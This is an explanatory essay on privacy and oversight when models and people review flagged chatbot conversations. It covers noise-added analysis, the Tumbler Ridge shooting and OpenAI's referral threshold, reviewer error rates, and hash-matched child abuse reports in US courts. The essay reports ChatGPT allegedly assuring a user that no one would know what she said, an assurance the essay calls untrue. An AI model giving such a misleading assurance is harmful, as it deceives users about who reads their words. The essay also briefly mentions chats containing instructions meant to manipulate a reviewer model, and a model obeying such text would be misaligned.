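Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google, adds noise when forming groups, counting their members and counting keywords. The model that writes a group's description receives only the most frequent keywords, chosen from a fixed list of about 200, and never the conversations. Without noise, Urania covered 91 percent of the topics that a simplified version of Clio found. Coverage was 72 percent at the weakest privacy setting and 8 percent at the strictest, where the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting was fairly loose, since its values of ε add up to 5. In the worst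 case, that would let the neighbor's confidence rise from 50 to 99 percent.

Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) later used Urania to study image editing with Google's Gemini in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analyzing 2.1 million real conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04. They could still describe about 800 groups after excluding any with fewer than 50 conversations, but some measures, such as the length of users' requests, were too noisy for precise comparisons. Random sampling probably helped them reach such a low ε, because an observer can't tell whether a given conversation was in the sample. A misuse reviewer can't rely on random sampling because it has to read every flagged conversation. The privacy guarantee also applies to single conversations, so it is weaker for someone who contributed fifty.

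Newer methods lose less information if analysts know their questions in advance. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) converts conversations into a table of categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. On public chats, it answered 53 to 63 percent of test questions correctly, depending on the privacy setting, compared with 6 to 7 percent for Urania. However, the questions were of the kind SHIP was built to answer. SHIP did badly at recovering long sequences of topics, which could matter for misuse that develops step by step.

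Differential privacy could protect published statistics about a reviewer, such as how many flags it dismissed for each rule. It can't protect the review of a single conversation, because it requires that the result hardly change if the novelist's chat is removed, and a verdict on that chat has to depend on it.

### Limiting what a reviewer can pass on

For single reviews, a company can restrict the form of the output. Left to write freely, a reviewer might note that "the user, a crime novelist who recently lost his job, asked when the guards change at the courthouse". With fixed fields, it could record only this:

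- Category: planning violence
- Severity: 3 of 5
- Rule: section 4
- Fictional context: yes
- Relevant messages: A31 and A40

An authorized person who needs the exact wording can open the two messages, and the access log will record it. Adding 40 rules and a yes-or-no field for fiction to the 100 combinations of category and severity imagined for OpenAI's alert would give the first four fields 8,000 possible combinations. That is still less information than two characters of ordinary text. Fixed fields also limit what a reviewer can reveal if the chat contains instructions meant to manipulate the reviewer, but they don't prevent a wrong verdict.

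Publishing fixed labels can still put users' privacy at risk. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use sorts conversations with five classifiers, each with up to 333 labels, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. The labels could form up to about four trillion combinations, so a rare one could identify a person if OpenAI released it.

Fixed fields explain little, and a banned user who appeals needs to know why the reviewer thought the courthouse question was serious. The company could let the reviewer write a short explanation and show it only to the people handling the case. It would store the explanation as it stores the conversation, outside the log and only until the deadline for appeals passes. The company also needs to delete error messages that may contain users' text on the same schedule.

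The simplest way to keep a reviewer agent's web searches from leaking the novelist's words outside the company is to run the agent without network access and give it local copies of whatever it needs. A downloaded map would be enough to check whether the courthouse is real. An offline agent would miss recent events, so the company might send cases that depend on them to a person.

When a company corrects its classifier with flagged conversations, it puts private text into the training data, and deleting the original conversation after 30 days does not remove its influence from the trained model. Annamalai and colleagues cite studies in which researchers recovered such text word for word from language models. A classifier that returns only a score exposes much less than a chatbot that writes sentences, but an attacker may still be able to test whether a particular text was in its training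 data.

A safer method is to train the classifier on invented conversations that reproduce its mistake. Engineers can use Clio's groups to learn what kind of conversation the classifier gets wrong without seeing a real one. Once they know that it mistakes Dungeons & Dragons statistics for threats, they can invent many characters to use in the training examples.

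## The Tumbler Ridge case and the threshold for sending a conversation to a person

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence. Its employees had read the conversations, and the company had considered calling the police but decided not to.

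OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and people reviewed them. The dispute is about the next step, reporting to the police, and how much evidence the company should need to take it.

### From the first flag to the shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse scans flagged the suspect's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Owen and Hayes (2026), two McGill University researchers, write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers, that the systems flagged her conversations several times that month. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that OpenAI at the time called the police only if a user seemed likely to injure someone seriously and soon. OpenAI said it found no planning that met this test, so it banned the account but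 did not contact the police.

The public learned of the ban on February 20, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the internal discussion. The RCMP, Canada's national police, confirmed to CKOM that OpenAI had contacted them only after the shootings. According to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, the attacker's name was public by then.

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the company's leadership rejected this advice (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). One complaint alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation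 (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved.

No court has tested these claims. A record of who recommended what, who made the final decision and which version of the criteria they used would settle most of the disagreement. OpenAI has not published such a record, if it has one.

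After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it found information tied to that account only after her name became public. For those eight months, the police knew nothing about the conversations, and OpenAI had lost track of a user who had worried its staff. A ban without a referral can leave everyone knowing less than before, unless the company can recognize the person when they return.

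### What the unsealed conversations add

British Columbia asked OpenAI for the attacker's conversations, and the company refused. On December 3, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed in the lawsuits, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed redactions only for advice on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and the province's privacy law, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. The company also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT.

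Mostly unredacted complaints became public on December 8. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a spring 2025 conversation in which Van Rootselaar wrote that she thought about carrying out "a mass casualty attack". When ChatGPT replied that such thoughts were common in people who had no intention of acting on them, she answered that she enjoyed them and sometimes thought about acting. In other exchanges, she said she had access to firearms and asked whether she should attack a shopping mall in Edmonton. ChatGPT allegedly told her that it would not call the police, and added: "You could tell me anything and no one would know."

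That was untrue. A chatbot can't phone the police, but the company that runs it scans conversations and can phone them. Users who believe such an assurance are mistaken about who may read what they write.

The spring messages came before the ban, but it isn't public whether the reviewers saw them in June. A person who read only the flagged passages about gun violence would have had less evidence than someone who also read that she enjoyed thinking about an attack. Johnson gives no date for the exchange about the mall, so it may have come after the ban.

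The complaints also quote only a small part of what she wrote. In a court filing described by EconoTimes, OpenAI says that its model declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 messages, and that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or any plaintiff. These figures support OpenAI's position that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. They are less helpful on whether she was dangerous, because a reviewer could consider the pattern of refusals, depending on what the refused prompts were about.

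### What OpenAI and the Canadian government did next

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on February 26. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today, The Logic reported. The company also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence (Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026)).

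O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had refined its criteria over the past several months with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and received no answer. "Several months" could mean that OpenAI had the broader criteria before the shooting and could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned.

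Solomon asked Altman to reassess every message flagged in the previous year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He later indicated that OpenAI had agreed to review old cases, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this (BetaKit, *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

A second review of those flags could find missed threats and also show how many harmless people would be reported to the police under the new criteria. OpenAI would learn this if reviewers applied the criteria to a year of flags without knowing what each user later did. Hiding the outcomes matters because it is easy to say after a massacre that one would have reported the killer.

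Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, blamed the way OpenAI assessed whether a threat was credible and imminent, and threatened legislation. Owen and Hayes argued that a revised version of the country's proposed online harms law should cover chatbots. Solomon was more cautious, saying on April 30 that he wanted to see what OpenAI had provided before regulating, because "hard cases make bad laws", according to Lethbridge News Now (2026). The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, was then working with OpenAI to get access to the company's safety protocols.

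Altman apologized to the town in a letter that spring, but talks with the families broke down. Lawyers announced 30 new lawsuits in early September. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for them, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on September 21, and by mid-November there were 41 lawsuits.

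### Whether the company had a duty to warn

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The court has scheduled a hearing for February 11, 2027, according to EconoTimes.

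If a duty to warn applied only when an employee knew of a threat, a company could reduce its liability by letting fewer employees read flagged conversations. If a model reviewed them instead, a court would have to decide whether the company knew what the model had read. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the plaintiffs can at least point to two employees who reportedly objected. If a model had dismissed the flag, there would be no such witnesses, and without a log there might be no evidence of the review.

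### OpenAI's route to the police, and Anthropic's rule

Under the process that OpenAI described in April 2026, a limited number of cases go from the first human reviewers to a deeper investigation. Investigators rate the overall risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. To meet the test for calling the police, a risk to others must be "imminent and credible", meaning close in time and believable.

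OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. This flexibility seems sensible, but it makes decisions harder to check. An auditor can easily confirm whether a conversation named a target, whereas checking a flexible judgment requires the reviewer's reasons and the text they relied on.

OpenAI handles suicide risk differently. ChatGPT offers crisis resources and encourages the user to contact professionals or people they trust. If a parent has linked a teenager's account to their own, OpenAI may notify the parent when its system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The parent receives only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. In April, the company announced a similar feature for adults who name a trusted contact. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it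 most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

A person can be a danger to both themselves and others. Corley noted that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with her mental health. If a reviewer model has to choose one category for such a user, it may choose self-harm, which would prevent a referral to the police. Letting the model record both risks would be safer.

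In 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose personal data if it decided this was necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. This gave Anthropic more discretion than OpenAI's rule, since the danger didn't have to be imminent and could be to the user alone. But the policy didn't commit Anthropic to calling anyone, or specify who would decide and on what evidence.

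### A day with 100 million conversations

Most threats are far harder to find than these rules suggest, because they are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one day and 100 of them contain real threats. A classifier catches 95 of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other conversations. A reviewer model then reads everything the classifier flagged and passes on 90 percent of the real threats and 1 percent of the false alarms to human reviewers.

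| Group of conversations | Real threats | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations that day | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 99.9 million |
| Flagged | 95 | about 100,000 |
| Flagged, then dismissed by the model | 9 or 10 | about 99,000 |
| Flagged, then passed to a person | 85 or 86 | about 1,000 |

People therefore receive about 1,085 cases, of which 8 percent are real. Without the model they would receive about 100,000, of which fewer than 0.1 percent are real. At five minutes per case, the model reduces the work from more than 8,000 hours a day to about 90, or from about 1,000 full-time reviewers to 11.

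The company could also make the model more cautious. Suppose it passes on 98 percent of the real threats and 5 percent of the false alarms. People then receive about 5,090 cases, including seven or eight more real threats. Finding each additional threat takes them around 44 hours of reading, which a large company can easily staff. The loss of privacy matters more, because employees would read the conversations of another 4,000 harmless people every day.

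### Looking for threats among the dismissals

The nine or ten real threats that the model dismissed are the hardest of the day's cases to account for, because nobody appeals a dismissal and no employee has seen the conversation. To find them, people have to read some of the dismissed conversations before the company deletes the text.

Rereading a random sample is the obvious check, but it works poorly when threats are this rare. About one dismissal in 10,400 is a real threat. If p is that share and a person rereads n dismissals, the chance of finding at least one threat is

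1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 percent chance, n has to be about 31,000, nearly a third of the day's dismissals. Reading them would take about 2,600 hours, almost 30 times as long as reviewing the cases the model sent to a person.

Alternatively, the company can spread the check over time. If people reread 1,000 dismissals a day, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one real threat within about a month. That helps measure the model, but it may be too late to stop the person who wrote the message.

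The check is much more efficient if people focus on the cases where the model was unsure. Suppose seven of the real threats are among the 5,000 dismissals the model was least confident about. Rereading 2,000 of those dismissals gives a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of those threats.

The remaining two or three threats are among the 94,000 dismissals that the model was confident about. If people stopped checking those, the company would never learn of a type of threat that the model confidently misreads. To keep some check, the company could have people reread 1 percent of these dismissals, or 940 a day.

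To estimate the total number of missed threats, the company has to weight each one it finds by the number of cases it represents. A threat from the uncertain group counts as 2.5 because people reread two in five of those cases, while a threat from the confident group counts as 100 because they reread only one in 100. Finding a single threat in the confident group therefore changes the estimate a lot, so an estimate based on one day of data would be nearly useless, and one based on a year would be much more reliable. People outside the company can repeat the calculation only if the log also records how likely each case was to be selected.

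Even a perfect check of the dismissals would miss the five threats that the classifier never flagged. The company would have to sample unflagged conversations, where only one in 20 million is a real threat, or add test conversations with known answers to the traffic.

### Which cases go to a person, and how soon

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p now be the probability that a case is real, M the harm from missing a real case, and F the harm from escalating a false one. Escalating does less expected harm than dismissing when

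p > F / (F + M)

If missing a planned attack is 1,000 times as bad as having an employee read a harmless conversation, the model should send a person any conversation with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of involving a planned attack. Missing a threat to spray graffiti on a courthouse is much less serious, so the threshold for those cases should be higher. A single threshold for every category would send people too many minor cases or too few serious ones.

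Under the same formula, referring a conversation to the police requires a higher threshold than sending it to a human reviewer, because an unnecessary police visit does far more harm than an unnecessary reading. If missing an attack is only five times as bad as a wrongful referral, the threshold is about 17 percent. The average case in the example has a probability of 8 percent, so a person would have to find further evidence before calling the police. If missing an attack is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 5 percent, and the company should report the average case before anyone has read it. Few people would accept that result, but it follows from a ratio that many might find reasonable. If a company publishes only the words "imminent and credible", outsiders can't tell what ratio it uses.

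A person should make any decision that the company cannot reverse. The company can restore a suspended account, but it can't undo a police visit to someone's home. Legally required reports, such as those about child abuse images, follow separate rules. Dismissing a flag can also become irreversible, because nobody can reconsider the case once the text has been deleted. A company could therefore require a person to confirm the dismissal of any flag in its most severe category before it deletes the conversation.

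Reviews need time limits because an imminent threat can't wait in a queue for two days. The company might allow one hour for the most severe flags and a day for the rest. A case that exceeds its limit should automatically go to a more senior person, and the log should record the delay. Otherwise an overloaded team can in effect dismiss cases by not reaching them.

### People who approve a machine's advice

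Sending a case to a person helps only if that person makes their own judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. Reviewing chats differs from reading scans, but chat reviewers often have less training than radiologists and rarely learn how a case turned out.

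This problem gets worse when real threats are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. In the example, about one in twelve of the conversations sent to human reviewers contains a real threat. If the reviewers also missed 16 percent, they would overlook 13 or 14 of the 85 real threats that reached them.

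Policymakers who require human oversight often assume that people can do it well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He warned that these policies can make a faulty system look legitimate and shift the blame to the person who signed off.

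A company can make reviewers less likely to follow a model's wrong recommendation by hiding it until they have recorded a verdict. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs. They reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked them less. They also take longer, so a company under pressure to clear its queue may be tempted to drop them.

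The log can help show whether reviewers are just approving the model's advice. If a reviewer agrees with the model in 99.5 percent of cases and spends 12 seconds on each, they are probably not reading long conversations. High agreement alone is weak evidence, because the model may be right. Planting cases in which the model's advice is deliberately wrong is a better test.

None of this is known to explain the June 2025 decision. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers did form their own judgment and their superiors overruled them. The audit trail therefore has to cover the case as it moves up through the company, including the name or number of each person who changed the recommendation and their reasons.

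### How low the threshold for the police should be

British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The police can check things that an AI company can't, such as earlier calls to the same address or whether someone in the house owns a gun. A referral also need not lead to an arrest, because an officer may decide after a short check that nothing more is needed. On this view, a company that waits for proof of an imminent attack is doing the police's job with less information than they have.

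A call to the police in June 2025 may or may not have stopped the attack in February 2026. The police would have needed legal grounds to act and would have had to stay involved for eight months. But OpenAI now says it would make that call, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a referral would have been pointless.

The civil-liberties case against a lower threshold starts with the number of harmless people it would affect. If the company in the example reported all 1,085 cases, the police would receive the names of about 1,000 innocent people a day. If human reviewers first cleared 95 percent of those people, about 50 a day would remain, or more than 18,000 a year. Some would be novelists, and others would be people in distress, for whom an unexpected visit from armed officers can be dangerous. The police would also have less time for real threats.

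A chatbot company also operates in many countries, so if it reports people on weaker evidence everywhere, it will report some to police forces that treat political protest as a threat. And since the company searches everyone's conversations, a low threshold gives the police some of the benefits of mass surveillance without needing a warrant.

People may also stop talking about violent thoughts if they expect to be reported to the police. Some evidence comes from laws on psychotherapists. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared US states that introduced a duty to warn at different times and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5 percent. Patients may have hidden their thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The comparison can't rule out every other cause, and the result may not apply to chatbots. Still, it is a reason to doubt that more reporting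 always makes people safer.

The companies could make this argument less speculative. O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", and a count of referrals by country would be a start. Outsiders would also need to know how many of the people OpenAI reported turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI can't find that out alone, so the police would have to tell it the outcomes.

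## Child abuse image reports that no person has viewed

OpenAI can decide whether to tell the police about a user who may be planning violence, but US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse images that they learn of on their services. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that has run a reporting system, the CyberTipline, since 1998 and passes them to the police. Companies use software to find known images and can send a report before any employee has looked at the file. US courts disagree about whether the police may then open the file without a warrant.

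### How software recognizes a known image

The usual technique is hash matching. In *United States v. Johnson* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how Google does it. A trained employee or contractor looks at a file and confirms that it shows child abuse. Google adds the file's hash, but not the file itself, to a database, and its software compares the hashes of new uploads with those stored there. Companies can also use a shared list of 12.1 million hashes. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies use that list, and NCMEC analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash.

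Exact hashes almost never match by accident. One common type, MD5, is 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 values. If a company compared a billion innocent uploads with 12.1 million hashes, it could expect about 4 × 10^−23 accidental matches. However, an expert can deliberately build two files with the same MD5 value.

Exact matching is easy to evade, though, because changing a single pixel changes the hash, so companies also use hashes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 gray squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each that isn't. Two pictures might count as a match if their 64-digit codes differ in at most five places. Each known picture then matches about 8.3 million codes instead of one, so an innocent picture with a similar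 pattern of light and dark could match.

A file can also correctly match an earlier file that was mislabeled. The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) cites a case in which Facebook reported a matched file that did not meet the federal definition of child pornography.

### 21 million reports in a year

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. All but about 170,000 of the reports came from companies, and five companies sent more than three quarters of them. Only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos were unique. NCMEC identified about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

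Reports connected to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but this increase is a poor measure of how much abuse material people made with AI. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning its models' training data. A researcher explained on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that Amazon's software had found copies of known images of real victims. Amazon said it could not provide details that would help the police because the data came from third parties, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

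Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, still six times as many as the year before. More than 182,000 of them involved people who possessed AI-made abuse images, generated them or tried to. OpenAI sent about 80 times as many reports of all kinds in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*, which cites *Wired*.

A report has limited use if it doesn't help the police find anyone. NCMEC lists 12 companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to determine where the offense took place. Four of them are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI in early 2026.

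### The four attachments in *United States v. Wilson*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before a search, but it doesn't restrict private companies. If a private party has already searched something, the police may repeat that search without a warrant as long as they don't go further. In the leading case, from 1984, FedEx employees opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. Federal agents could look at the same bags because they learned nothing the employees didn't already know.

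On June 4, 2015, Google's software matched four images that Luke Wilson had attached to emails. Google sent them to NCMEC with the label "A1", an industry code for a sex act involving a child who has not reached puberty. No Google employee had opened Wilson's files, and NCMEC forwarded them without opening them either. An officer in San Diego then looked at all four without a warrant and described them in detail in an application to search Wilson's email account. That search led to a search of his home, where officers found thousands of images. A court sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

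In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled that the officer had needed a warrant and overturned the conviction. The judges held that he had gone further than Google because he learned what the images showed, whereas the code had given only a general category, and because he intruded on Wilson's privacy by viewing files that nobody else had viewed.

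The government argued that a Google employee had already seen identical images in someone else's account. The Ninth Circuit replied that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so looking at a stranger's copy doesn't remove Wilson's privacy in his own. It compared the case to a 1980 case in which a package of obscene films reached the wrong recipient. The recipient read the descriptions on the boxes and called the FBI, whose agents watched the films without a warrant. The Supreme Court found that the agents had needed a warrant. The Ninth Circuit thought they would have needed one even if the recipient had once seen another copy of the same film.

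A California state court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same four images a year earlier.

### Why other courts disagree

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already ruled, in 2018 and 2020, that the police could open matched files without a warrant. The Fifth Circuit compared opening the file to a quick chemical test that only confirms what a suspicious powder is. The Sixth Circuit relied on the accuracy of hash matching.

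The Eleventh Circuit gave the fullest reply to *Wilson* in *United States v. Brillhart*, decided on July 9, 2026. The judges rejected the comparison with a film box because a label only describes a film, while software calculates a hash from every part of the file. They also thought a computer comparing hashes was less likely to confuse two images than a person looking at them. An employee had already judged an identical image, so the officer was virtually certain to find nothing new of importance.

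Much of the disagreement is about what counts as knowing what is in a file. A match between exact hashes is excellent evidence that two files are the same, but nobody can tell from a hash what either file shows. According to the record in *Wilson*, Google kept only the hashes, so its employees could not have retrieved the earlier image to describe it. The Eleventh Circuit's argument is convincing on the risk of a mistaken match, but less convincing on whether the officer learned anything by looking at the file.

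The Fourth Circuit sided with the Ninth in March 2026, as the Second Circuit had in *United States v. Maher* (2024). Wisconsin's highest court allowed a warrantless search in January 2026, although nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed the video, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). In April, the defendant asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Wisconsin at first declined to reply, but the Court requested a response, according to its docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026).

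On July 31, the D.C. Circuit called the question unclear and left it open. Google's video software counts slightly altered copies as matches, so the judges could not tell whether the defendant's files were identical to anything an employee had seen. They knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search.

Courts often admit the evidence even when they find that the police needed a warrant. The Second, Fourth and D.C. Circuits all did so, for example because the officer had acted in good faith or because the link between the illegal search and the later evidence was too weak. In *Wilson*, the government did not make such an argument on appeal.

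### The box marked "File Viewed by Company"

The form companies use to report to the CyberTipline has a "File Viewed by Company" checkbox for each file. In the states that follow *Wilson*, that box largely determines what the police may do next. If a person at the company viewed the file, an officer can open it immediately. Otherwise the officer may need a warrant.

In *Lowers*, Google reported 156 files from one account and indicated that an employee had opened 31 of them. A detective in Virginia then opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant, which the Fourth Circuit found unconstitutional. She could have opened any of the 31 without a warrant because a Google employee had already opened them.

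Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, studied the CyberTipline by interviewing 66 people from industry, law enforcement and civil society. Companies often leave blank the box for reporting that a person has viewed the file, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of the study, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children then can't open the file, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the center counts as part of the government or its agent. Some of these files are widely shared memes that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material but won't lead the police to an abuser, and officers may spend hours closing such cases.

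The same ruling makes it risky for NCMEC to tell companies how to fill in the form. If NCMEC told them what to look for, a court might treat the companies as government agents too, and their searches would then generally need warrants. The researchers suggested that another nonprofit publish the guidance.

Several key improvements followed within months, according to Pfefferkorn's *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the time that companies must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year, and required them to report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children. The act did not settle whether a person has to view a file first, a question the Stanford researchers wanted the Supreme Court to decide.

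Police can usually get a warrant. The Ninth Circuit ruled in May 2026 that a hash match can help justify one even if no officer has viewed the file, because the law requires only a "fair probability" of finding evidence, as the legal digest *5/26/26* (2026) reports. But warrants take time. NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to US states in 2025. If one in ten needed a warrant and each took two hours, police and courts would spend 380,000 hours on warrants.

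Companies have reasons not to look at every file, including the harm to employees who view abuse all day. A company could also check the box for viewed files when nobody has looked. An access log would let an auditor catch this.

### A father's medical photographs

Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has reported before. Google therefore also uses a classifier to detect new abuse images, which can wrongly flag an innocent photograph as abuse.

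Kashmir Hill described such a mistake in the *New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark, noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account. Two days later, Google closed the account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone service.

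An employee had reviewed the images after the software flagged them. Google later told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. The reviewers had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably an innocent family moment. Mark had explained the infection, but Google rejected his appeal.

The San Francisco police obtained warrants for the contents of his account and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again, but the company stood by its decision.

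The human check failed here because the reviewer had the photographs but not the messages to the doctor, and a medical photograph can look much like an abusive one. The police had more context, but they could not make Google reopen the account. A company may reasonably set stricter rules than the criminal law, but if it closes an account because it suspects a crime and the police find none, a different reviewer should at least reconsider the case. European law now gives users a formal way to contest such closures.

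### Why OpenAI keeps flagged images

OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention. It bases this exception on its legal duty to report apparent abuse material.

The law doesn't require a company to search for child abuse images. The duty to report begins when the company has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offense, and a company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined. If OpenAI deleted each flagged image immediately, it would have little to report, and the Stanford researchers found that a hash without the file isn't enough for a useful report.

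Manual review probably serves two further purposes. A classifier's flag on a new image is only a suspicion, so someone has to look at the image to tell whether it shows abuse or, for example, a rash. Review by a person also lets the police open the file without a warrant, even in states that follow *Wilson*.

The exception could affect customers with good reasons to want zero data retention. If a children's hospital used OpenAI's models to analyze photographs of skin conditions, an OpenAI employee might see a patient's picture. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of flagged images that turn out to be innocent.

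### From a matching file to a model's judgment

When software finds an exact hash match, a person has already judged an identical file. A model reviewing a new conversation has no earlier human judgment of the same text to rely on. If a model flagged the novelist's question about the courthouse guards, nobody would have decided beforehand that those words, coming after those chapters, were a threat.

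This makes it hard to apply even the rulings that favor police. The Eleventh Circuit accepted Google's match because an employee had seen the same image, but it expressly did not decide whether a private search requires human involvement. The Ninth Circuit would require a person to have viewed the file itself. Neither ruling clearly allows police to open a private conversation without a warrant just because a model flagged it. However, both rulings concern images, and courts may treat text differently.

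Judge A. Raymond Randolph went further in a separate opinion in the D.C. Circuit case. He compared Google's software to a dog that sniffs luggage for drugs, and wrote that it made no constitutional difference that no person had viewed the files. But police learn from a dog's reaction only whether drugs may be present, whereas a reviewer model can write a paragraph about the novelist's plot, his marriage and his town.

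A model's verdict is also harder to repeat than a hash match. A defense expert can recalculate a file's hash and should get the same value. To rerun the model, the expert would need the same version of it, its instructions and the full conversation, and the result might still differ between runs. Even a consistent verdict could be consistently wrong. Someone who has both files can check a disputed hash match by comparing them, but a threatening conversation has no reference copy to compare it with.

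The evidence for a model's reliability would have to come from tests on conversations whose correct classification is already known. In *Lowers*, the prosecutor put the chance of a false hash match at less than one in 9.2 quintillion but had submitted no evidence for that figure. The Fourth Circuit refused to use reliability findings from other cases. A prosecutor who relied on a reviewer model might similarly need test results for the version that flagged the conversation.

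A flag from a model could still help the police get a warrant if enough such flags were correct. In the invented example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, only 8 percent of the cases the model sent to people were real threats, and a judge would probably want more evidence than that.

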